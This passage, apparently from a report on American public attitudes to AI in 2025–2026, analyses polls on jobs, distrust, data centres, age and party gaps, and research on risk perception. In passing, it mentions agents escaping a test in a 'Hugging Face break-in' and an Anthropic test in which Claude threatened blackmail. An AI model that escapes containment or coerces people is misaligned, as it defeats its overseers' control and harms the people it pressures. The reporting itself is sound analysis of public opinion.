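| Democrats | 49% | 78% | 24% | 54% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 35% | 81% | 26% | 52% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39% | 71% | 34% | 56% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 36% | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 39% | 66% | 35% | 43% |
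| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31% | 57% | – | 19% |

For most of these groups, a gap of less than about 9 points may be sampling error.

### Jobs

If people fear AI because they fear for their livelihoods, general worry should rise when job fears rise, and the workers who feel most threatened should be the most negative about AI.

The timing is consistent with job fears contributing to the wider unease about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. The 14-point rise in expected job losses is far outside sampling error. The 9-point rise in workers' concern about their own jobs probably is too, since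 the margin on that change would be about 6 points if Quinnipiac reached as many workers in 2025 as in 2026.

The comparison between white-collar and blue-collar workers is harder to reconcile with job fear as the main cause of unease. About half of white-collar workers use AI in their jobs, against 18% of blue-collar workers, and they are more concerned about losing those jobs (32% against 22%). But blue-collar workers more often expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (59% against 50%). Both gaps are close to the limit of sampling error.

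Income gives a similar result. Concern about one's own job differs little between poor and comfortable households, at 30 to 32% in every income group below $200,000 and 21% above it. Expected benefit differs more. In households below $50,000, 26% of people think AI will do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 52% in households above $200,000. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) published its first AI survey, Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noticed the same divide, with lower-income Americans tending to see a threat where richer ones saw a benefit. People may doubt that they will share in the gains from AI even if their jobs are no more at risk than those of richer people.

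Polls disagree about whether Democrats fear for their jobs more than Republicans do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced. Quinnipiac's poll, taken in the same weeks, found workers in the two parties about equally worried. Annenberg counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which may have added some anxious workers to the Democratic group. Its question also covered reduced hours, a more ordinary fear than the obsolescence Quinnipiac asked about.

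Gen Z is the generation most likely to expect fewer jobs, but its employed members are no more worried about their own jobs than Gen X. One reason could be that Quinnipiac asked only employed people about their own jobs, which leaves out graduates still looking for work. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 45% expected AI to hurt their careers and 10% expected it to help. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. It is therefore unclear whether young people are the most pessimistic about work, though Gallup finds that their views of AI, including its effect on jobs, worsened more than other adults' in 2026.

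### Worry for society and worry for oneself

More people worry about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. While 70% expect fewer jobs, 30% fear for their own. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effect on society and 35% about its effect on their own lives. Travis M. compared each person's two answers and found that 43% were more concerned for society, 54% were equally concerned, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

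Simple probability explains part of the gap between how people rate AI's risk to society and how they rate the risk to themselves. Suppose AI will put one worker in ten out of a job, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Every worker could then reasonably call the risk to society high and her own risk fairly low. Some dangers are also collective. Many faked videos before an election can harm a country without harming any one viewer very much.

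In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of respondents saw generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) as very or extremely risky for society, 32% as that risky for the average American, and 23% as that risky for themselves. Collective dangers can explain why people see more risk to society than to the average American, but not why they see less risk to themselves than to the average American, since the respondents, taken together, are the average Americans. If the risk falls on a minority, most people would be right to think themselves safer than average, but they would have to know that they are outside that minority.

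Personal optimism is the more likely explanation for much of that second drop. Expected benefits did not drop in the same way, with 18.6% expecting large benefits for the average American and 21.1% for themselves. People apparently think they are about as likely as anyone to gain from AI but less likely to be hurt by it.

The dangers that people rate highest are mostly collective. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, participants rated misinformation highest, followed by scams and manipulation, then the use of AI for authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. Job loss came fourth, concentration of power fifth, and the handing over of more and more decisions to AI seventh. The top three were rated clearly higher than the concerns below fourth place, but the order among those lower concerns is uncertain because their averages are so close.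 Suffering by AI systems came last by a wide margin. Participants could rate only the concerns that Clearer Thinking listed, which did not include data centres.

Chapman University in California, which surveys Americans' fears every year, found a similar order in spring 2026 when it ranked dangers from AI alongside other kinds of danger. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and that AI hurting the economy came seventh. These were the first fears about AI to reach Chapman's top ten. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, though still in the top 25. The ranking doesn't show how frightened people are or how far third place was behind second. But in both surveys, which used different lists, AI's possible effects on politics ranked above its possible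 effects on employment. Fear of corrupt officials has topped Chapman's list year after year, so some of the fear of AI in politics may be a long-standing fear of politicians that now extends to their use of AI.

### Distrust

*Tech's own goal*, an article in IPS Journal, argues that distrust matters because most people cannot assess a safety claim about a language model and instead judge the institutions that make it. The article draws parallels with genetically modified food and vaccines. In 2020 only 27% of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe, although about 88% of scientists in one survey did. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, which the article attributes mainly to falling trust in institutions.

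Many Americans distrust the people building AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 5% said that people or organisations representing their interests were in charge of AI development, 47% said they were not, and 46% didn't know enough to say. In the CNBC survey, between 65% and 81% of young adults said they did not trust each of nine named industry figures to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best and Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir did worst. Many respondents had probably never heard of some of the nine, so part of this is distrust of the job rather than the person. The Straits Times reported that 73% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

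Many people think AI companies have both selfish and beneficial aims. When CBS News (2026) asked adults in May about several possible aims, 78% said the companies want to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, and 71% to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore think the companies want both more power and scientific and medical advances.

Distrust of AI's leaders goes with greater worry when people are compared by party or by how much they say they know about AI, but not by gender or generation. Democrats and independents are much more likely than Republicans to say that these leaders do not represent them, and also more likely to be very concerned. Among people who say they know a great deal about AI, 64% say its leaders do not represent them and 50% are very concerned, compared with 29% and 31% of those who say they know hardly anything. Women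 are no more likely than men to feel unrepresented, but they are 12 points more likely to be very concerned. Millennials feel less represented than baby boomers but worry exactly as much.

Distrust alone also can't explain the recent rise in worry, because it was already widespread. In July 2023, 82% of voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). That figure had little room to grow.

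The parallel with vaccines fails in one respect. Scientists offered reassurance about vaccines and a distrustful public rejected it, but some of the most alarming statements about AI come from inside the industry. A person who distrusts Anthropic might fear what it builds, or might dismiss its warnings as advertising, as the Christian scientist Gavin Merrifield half suspected in September. Distrust therefore leads to fear only when combined with some other belief, such as that the technology is powerful.

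### Losing the ability to decide

If people fear AI because it could take away their personal agency, those who use it most should worry most, since they could come to depend on it. The evidence for this is mixed. The Pulse of NH reports that 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The figure was 67% among those under 50, which implies one in the mid or high fifties among older people. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that younger voters are also the most likely to use AI, and the decline of human skills was a recurring theme in people's written answers. But Chapman found that heavy users worry less about AI than others do.

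People also fear losing abilities other than decision-making. A Pew Research Center survey found that 53% of Americans thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% thought it would improve it. Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina asked the public and several hundred experts similar questions about 2035, and the public was considerably more negative about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. This doesn't show which group is right, because the experts may know more about AI but parents may know more about how it affects homework.

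All these questions ask about "people", which probably inflates the answers, because respondents tend to worry more about society than about themselves. What Americans accept for themselves is a better guide. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Around half thought AI should play no part in such decisions. Quinnipiac found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedule. Even if an AI tool proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want both the AI and a human to read them, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

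This resistance is only partly about losing one's own abilities. It is also about having no say in how others use AI. A man who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to his bank can throw the draft away, but if the bank uses AI to refuse his loan, he can't discard the decision and may have nobody to argue with. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose chief worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

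### Data centres

Data centres house the computers that run AI, and for many people they are the only part of the industry that could be built near their homes. If local burdens drive the opposition, people in rural areas, where companies plan most of the new sites, should object most, and they should object much more to a centre nearby than to one in another state.

Americans do cite local burdens. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% favoured one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac read out only those three reasons, so respondents who objected to AI itself, or to the company, could not say so.

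Opinion has since quickly become more negative. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports on two Pew surveys, one conducted in January and the other in July and August with 10,548 adults.

| Data centres are mostly bad for … | January 2026 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | 39% | 54% |
| home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| quality of life of people nearby | 30% | 49% |
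| local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Developers promise jobs and tax revenue, and the shares of people who doubt these benefits also grew. Among rural residents, the share who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%.

By October, 72% of adults opposed a data centre in their own community, according to the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. Opposition was 78% in rural areas and 69% in cities, a gap that local burdens such as strain on the water supply could explain. It is harder to explain that way why Democrats were 23 points more opposed than Republicans, or why adults under 30 were 11 points more opposed than those 65 or older. And 66% opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, only 6 points fewer than opposed one nearby, so most opponents do not simply want them built somewhere else.

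The level of opposition a poll records depends on the answers it offers. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a neutral answer in February and March, 30% chose it, opposition fell to 49%, and 21% were in favour (*AI Topline*, 2026). Among Republicans, 34% were neutral, so a good part of the Republican opposition in other polls may be mild.

A local fight also gives people an outlet for complaints that have little to do with water. *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, who told the Associated Press that decisions "are being made for the company, not for the community". People could make the same complaint about chatbots, but planning boards don't hold hearings on them. In the same poll, by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of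 Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. About 3 in 10 were that concerned about air travel or meat production. Either many Americans misjudge the relative damage, or their feelings about AI affect their answers about its electricity use.

### Young Americans and older Russians

Young Americans appear the most pessimistic in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, where 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those 40 or older. An AP-NORC poll from the same month also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older.

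Older Russians are more worried about AI than younger ones. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI might get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports that 49% of those aged 18 to 29 thought the fears were justified, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 44, 62% of those aged 45 to 59, and 68% of those over 60. The newspaper puts the national total at more than 60%, but the two answers it reports, 18% "definitely" justified and 41% "rather" justified, add up to 59%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the unrounded figures would still add up to less than 60%.

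The two polls do not show that young Russians are calmer than young Americans, because the questions differed. The Americans judged AI as a whole, which includes jobs, cheating at school and fake videos. The Russians judged whether fears of losing control of machines are justified, and people can consider a fear justified without sharing it. A 22-year-old in either country could easily think that AI is ruining the job market and that fears of runaway machines are exaggerated. Russians over 60 who fill in online surveys may also differ from those who don't.

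No simple rule about age fits both countries. Older Americans judge AI less harshly than younger ones, so older people are not always the most afraid of unfamiliar technology. Young Russians are the most likely to call the fear of losing control exaggerated, so growing up with AI does not always make people hostile to all of it. Even within the United States the pattern depends on the question, since the generations in Quinnipiac's poll hardly differ in how many are very concerned.

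Comparing more countries would test the distrust explanation, because trust in government varies far more between countries than within one. In a 17-country study that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, but 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain, according to Axios. If distrust drives worry, the Chinese should be among the least worried and the British among the most. Checking this would require measures of worry and trust from the same countries in the same year, and KPMG collected its answers before ChatGPT came out. Some Chinese respondents may also have felt it was safer to express confidence in their government.

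### What correlations leave open

Clearer Thinking's data make it hard to name a single cause of worry about AI, because the 16 concerns rise and fall together. People who worry about deepfakes, for example, tend to worry about job losses and killer drones too. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Any one of these fears will therefore go with worry about AI in general, so finding that link does not single it out as the cause. Part of the common factor may also come from some people choosing the upper end of any scale.

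It is just as uncertain whether fear about jobs causes pessimism about AI or results from it. In the September CBS News poll, people who expected AI to eliminate jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in general. Fear of unemployment could have turned them against the technology, or they could have already disliked it and so been readier to expect job losses. Both views could also come from pessimism about the economy. In the CNBC survey, nearly 80% of young adults took a negative view of the American economy, and people who expect the economy to do badly will probably expect AI to make it worse.

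Democrats are more likely than Republicans to feel unrepresented by AI's leaders, to worry about AI's effect on the environment, and to disapprove of how President Trump handles AI (92% of Democrats disapprove). Any of these views could account for Democrats' greater concern, but most Democrats hold all of them, so a poll can't easily show how their concern would change if one of the views did. Distrust of the government in power doesn't explain all of the public's concern, since about half of Americans trust neither party on AI.

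The group comparisons can still rule out some explanations. Fear for one's own job is not the main source of worry, because white-collar workers are no more negative than blue-collar ones. Local burdens are not the main source of opposition to data centres, because national opposition is not much lower than local opposition. Women's greater worry does not come from greater distrust of AI's leaders. It could come from job fears, since working women are 16 points more likely than men to be concerned about their own jobs, or from a third factor that makes women more cautious about both AI and their jobs. Quinnipiac's figures fit either account. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change only what randomly chosen people believe about jobs and see whether their fear of AI changes too.

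## How people judge risks they cannot control, and what changes their minds

Besides comparing groups to learn what makes people worry, psychologists have studied since the 1970s why some hazards frighten people more than others that kill far more. Recently they have also run experiments in which randomly chosen people read different texts about AI.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people how risky they thought various activities and technologies were. Risk experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. Laypeople's ratings did not, even though they could estimate the deaths fairly well when asked. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

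Slovic then had people rate each hazard on a list of characteristics, and most of the ratings fell into two clusters, which he called dread and unknown risk. Dread covers whether people can control the hazard, whether it is fatal, whether it could kill many at once, and whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. Unknown risk covers whether the hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. How risky laypeople think something is follows dread most closely, according to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), which applied the method to online data storage. Some researchers add trust as a third dimension.

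Different kinds of AI fall in different places on these two dimensions. A chatbot scores low on dread because people choose to use it and can close the window, though any harm to their thinking might be slow and hard to notice. A data centre is fairly well understood, but its neighbours did not choose it and may pay for it through their electricity bills while the profits go elsewhere. Superintelligence would have almost every characteristic on both lists. It would be new and poorly understood, and it might be uncontrollable and fatal to everyone.

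Slovic's definition of dread includes lack of control, so it is unsurprising that people dread a machine nobody could switch off. His work is more useful for predicting what will fail to reassure them. If laypeople don't base their sense of risk on death tolls, telling them that AI agents have so far killed nobody will not reassure them much.

Dread explains only part of what people worry about. Clearer Thinking's participants were more concerned about misinformation and scams, which could not wipe out humanity, than about handing over decisions to AI. They had probably seen faked videos and received scam calls. People also consider how likely a danger is, and most find extinction hard to believe.

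People who think a technology is risky usually see less benefit in it, as *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes the same pattern for nuclear energy, genetically modified food and carbon capture. A powerful technology can be both useful and dangerous, so the pattern probably comes from how people think. Slovic proposed that people infer both the risk and the benefit from an overall good or bad feeling. A bad feeling that began with one complaint, such as a lost job, could therefore spread to everything else about AI. That would help explain why Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns rose and fell together.

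### How a small accident can cause a large reaction

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, working with Slovic and others, described how a society amplifies some risks and plays down others. Journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends each pass on part of the news about an accident, and can make it sound more or less alarming. People act on the version that reaches them, perhaps by avoiding a product, suing a company or demanding a law, and these actions have harmful consequences of their own. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules for the American nuclear industry and lasting opposition to it.

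How people judge a risk after an accident depends largely on what they think the accident reveals. People learn little about trains from a crash that kills 20 people, but a harmless failure in a new and dreaded technology may convince them that its makers don't understand it. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind, since it did little damage but showed that OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test. Coxon's resignation post then reached a huge audience, although it reported no new accident.

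The polls show less amplification than one might expect. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life got almost the same answers in September as in March. Kasperson's account is consistent with this, because it allows for risks that society plays down. But it is hard to test, because it describes how news becomes fear without predicting how much, and so fits both large and small reactions.

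### Turning to God or government

Lack of control is part of what makes a hazard frightening, and it may also change what people believe. In *God and the Government* (2008), the psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues set out compensatory control theory, which holds that people want to believe somebody controls events, and that they lean more on God or the state when they lose confidence in their own control.

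Kay's team tested it with four experiments:

- In three of them, the researchers lowered people's sense of control and then measured their beliefs. In the version that others later copied, volunteers recalled something good that had happened to them, either an event they had controlled or one they had not. (A good event made it less likely that a bad mood would explain the result.) Those who recalled a lack of control expressed stronger belief in a God who controls events. Lowering people's sense of control also made them readier to defend their political system.
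- The fourth experiment reversed the order. When the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside powers, people became more likely to imagine control that they didn't have.

The team also found, in data from many countries, that people who felt less control over their lives were more supportive of government control.

The best test of the theory went against it, although the theory appears to fit public reactions to AI very well. It predicts that people who feel that humans are losing control will turn to churches and regulators, and in 2026 many people did look to both. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) repeated the God experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the method before the team collected the data. People who recalled a lack of control did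 not believe more strongly in a controlling God, and the data gave moderate to strong evidence that there was no effect. Kay co-wrote the paper, so it is hard to blame the result on outsiders misunderstanding his method. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as the only replication of the 2008 paper, and as a failure.

The same study did support part of the theory. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* explains that Americans who generally felt less control over their lives believed more in a controlling God, though this pattern did not appear among the Dutch. This doesn't show that lacking control makes people religious, because someone who grew up believing that God decides what happens will naturally report less control of her own.

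The recall task may also be a poor way of making people feel powerless. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) analysed the memories that people produced in such experiments. The two groups' memories differed in control, but also in how emotional they were and what part of life they came from, so the task changed more than researchers intended. The same article lists other failures, including seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder that found no effect of lost control on magical thinking, belief in conspiracies and similar outcomes. If the task is flawed, the failures are weaker evidence against the theory, but Kay's original results are also weaker evidence for it.

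All that remains of the theory is a correlation in one country and a claim about government that Hoogeveen's team did not test. It is a poor basis for explaining why people worried about AI want regulation. A simpler explanation is that only a government can force a company to submit to inspections.

Religious people don't appear to be less worried about AI, though they might be if faith made up for a lack of control. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible developments, such as AI robots treating cancer patients and faked recordings in an election, and averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 7. With other traits held constant, each additional point on a 7-point scale of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern, so the most religious people were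 about half a point more concerned than the least religious.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from the damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that took this view and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". This claim can be tested. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should care less about present harms than people who don't.

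*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

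The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result in the second study pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and after they adjusted for testing so many, the result fell just short of statistical significance. The third study, with a larger sample of 4,800 people, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

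People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, as one would expect, but oddly, they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Taken literally, this means that human extinction would be about as significant as job losses and misinformation. Perhaps most people had already rated the impact of present harms so high that they had little room left on the scale. They may also never have seriously pictured extinction.

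The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of danger, but they do not settle whether institutions can attend to both. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject, whereas a reader can take on a second worry without dropping the first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Settling the question for institutions would require evidence about budgets and agendas, which a survey of readers cannot provide.

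Warnings of extinction seem to raise less concern about AI than messages about nearby harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found this when they tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and do not see themselves in stories about the end of the species. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and so needs effective messages, but their result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people are more concerned about present harms.

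### Human-like language and alarming content

Some critics blame fear of AI on the way people write about it. If journalists say that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers may imagine a creature with plans of its own and fear losing control of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using Americans from the survey platform Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

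Hou's team prepared two versions of the articles, one with human-like language and one without. In the first, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the second nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Some participants read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others read about systems that recommend films and products. A smaller group instead read unedited extracts about AI's dangers, including a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a report by Anthropic in which its model Claude threatened blackmail during a test. Hou's team had 815 participants after dropping people who failed a reading test.

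Three of the statements that people rated before reading, and three after, were about losing control. The table gives the average agreement with them on a five-point scale. (Hou's team calculated the changes from unrounded figures.)

| Text | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
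| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

People reported less fear of losing control after reading anything about AI, even several pages on catastrophe, but probably only because the statements they rated afterwards were harder to agree with. Before reading, they rated whether AI can influence opinions, whether humans may rely on it too much, and whether advanced systems may become harder to override. Afterwards, they rated whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, whether humans may be unable to control its harms, and whether they may be unable to turn it off. The first set is largely about personal agency, and the second is about losing control of machines.

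The groups can still be compared, since all of them rated the same statements. Human-like wording made very little difference. For the loss-of-control statements, with both technologies combined, the data were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one (a Bayes factor of about seven). For the articles about language models alone, the factor was about two, which Hou's team counts as inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible there. Those articles most resemble the news stories that critics complain about.

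The content of the articles mattered more. Hou's team asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after the reading. Readers of the alarming extracts became more negative by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while the other four groups became slightly more positive. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points among readers of the alarming extracts and rose in every other group.

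It is less clear whether the extracts made people more afraid of losing control. Hou's team compared the scores of people who read the alarming extracts before and after reading, and the result was inconclusive. But the change in the statements probably lowered scores in every group, and these readers had the smallest drop, which hints that their fear rose relative to the other groups. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot rule out that the articles about film recommendations calmed their readers instead.

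### A book talk at Harvard

A live event could change minds more than reading a few pages on a screen. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

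For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of respondents gave a higher answer afterwards, 61% gave the same answer and 7% gave a lower one. People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

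Self-selection limits what we can learn from this event. These people had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about the end of humanity, and their average estimate was already about 50% before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a very similar question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience's average therefore started about 34 points above the researchers', a gap more than five times as large as the rise during the event. Part of that gap may come from the question itself, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

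The rise itself is also uncertain. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of only 89 of about 180 attendees, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second form. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, and attendees who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous.

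The 12-point figure for newcomers comes from 15 people, nine of whom raised their estimate. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, since many people have not thought much about AI before a pollster asks them. A second survey some months later could show whether they kept their new estimates.

### Why use and worry rose together

Palm and colleagues found, as Chapman University did, that people who use AI worry about it less. Those who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on the 7-point concern scale, after allowing for gender, education, trust in science and other traits. But worry has risen along with use. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%.

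An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a town has 100 adults.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | All worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 14 (35%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 44 |
| Second year | 50 | 24 (48%) | 50 | 31 (62%) | 55 |

In both years, users were less worried than non-users, but worry rose by 12 or 13 percentage points within each group. If the rates had stayed at 35% for users and 50% for non-users, the ten extra users would have lowered the total slightly, from 44 worried people to 42 or 43. The total went up because the rise within each group was much larger than this effect.

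The share of people who are worried can rise among both AI users and non-users even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in the first year 14 of a town's 40 users are worried (35%), as are 30 of its 60 non-users (50%). Ten non-users, four of them worried, then start using AI. Now 18 of 50 users are worried (36%), as are 26 of 50 non-users (52%), but the town still has 44 worried people. That total can rise only if some people become more worried or new people move in. In Quinnipiac's polls the total did rise, so some Americans must have changed their minds.

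Using AI may also do little to calm people. Familiarity could reduce fear, or people who like technology could be both less worried and more likely to try it. Marketplace's reporter could not tell which from Chapman's data, and Palm's survey can't settle it either, since it was taken only once. Even if the whole difference came from use, a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale is small, about the same as the gap between men and women in the same survey. Users and non-users differed much more, by 0.86 points, in their support for developing AI. Slovic's two dimensions offer a reason why use may not calm people much, since using a chatbot makes AI more familiar but gives the user no more control over what the companies build next.

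### Is it a moral panic?

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" well known in 1972, in a book about how newspapers and officials exaggerated seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Sociologists who use the term today usually look for widespread concern, hostility toward a group, broad agreement that the group is a threat, a sudden rise and fall, and disproportion, meaning fear much greater than the danger. Disproportion is essential because without it a justified alarm could count as a panic.

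Showing that public fear is out of proportion requires an independent estimate of the danger. Researchers can count deaths for most hazards but not for extinction, so the nearest substitute is the judgment of people who know the technology. If AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is about right, it is reasonable for 73% of Americans to be concerned, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The 27% of voters who called extinction likely went far beyond that median, but they are a minority, and the researchers' answers are a weak standard. Kestin and Soares point out that knowing the technical obstacles might raise a researcher's estimate, while having chosen a career in AI might lower it.

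A danger can be hypothetical and still deserve attention, as nuclear war between the superpowers did throughout the Cold War. Some critics call the danger of extinction by AI imaginary, and *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article that described it as "a purely hypothetical risk".

The other signs of a moral panic are mixed. Concern is widespread, and many people distrust AI executives, but executives of wealthy companies can defend themselves much better than Cohen's teenagers could. Worry has not subsided, although the polls cover only about a year and a half. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, which does not fit a panic well.

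The argument that people's fear of AI is out of proportion to the risk is stronger for the environment. Americans worry more about AI's environmental effects than about those of air travel or meat production, which cause more greenhouse-gas emissions. But that worry is about electricity and water, so it is little evidence of whether people are wrong to fear losing control.

### Is it a by-product of industry hype?

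AI companies have a motive to exaggerate the dangers of their products. When a company warns that its model may be too powerful, it also tells investors that the model is powerful, and strict safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. Some critics conclude that the industry has stirred up public fear to sell its products.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a related argument, that talk of extinction produces hype and investment that distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation of why the talk and the investment grew together. ChatGPT's release brought attention and money to AI, and faster development then made more people worry about where it would lead. Both of the 2023 statements came out a few months after ChatGPT, which is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out that the warnings later helped companies raise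 more money.

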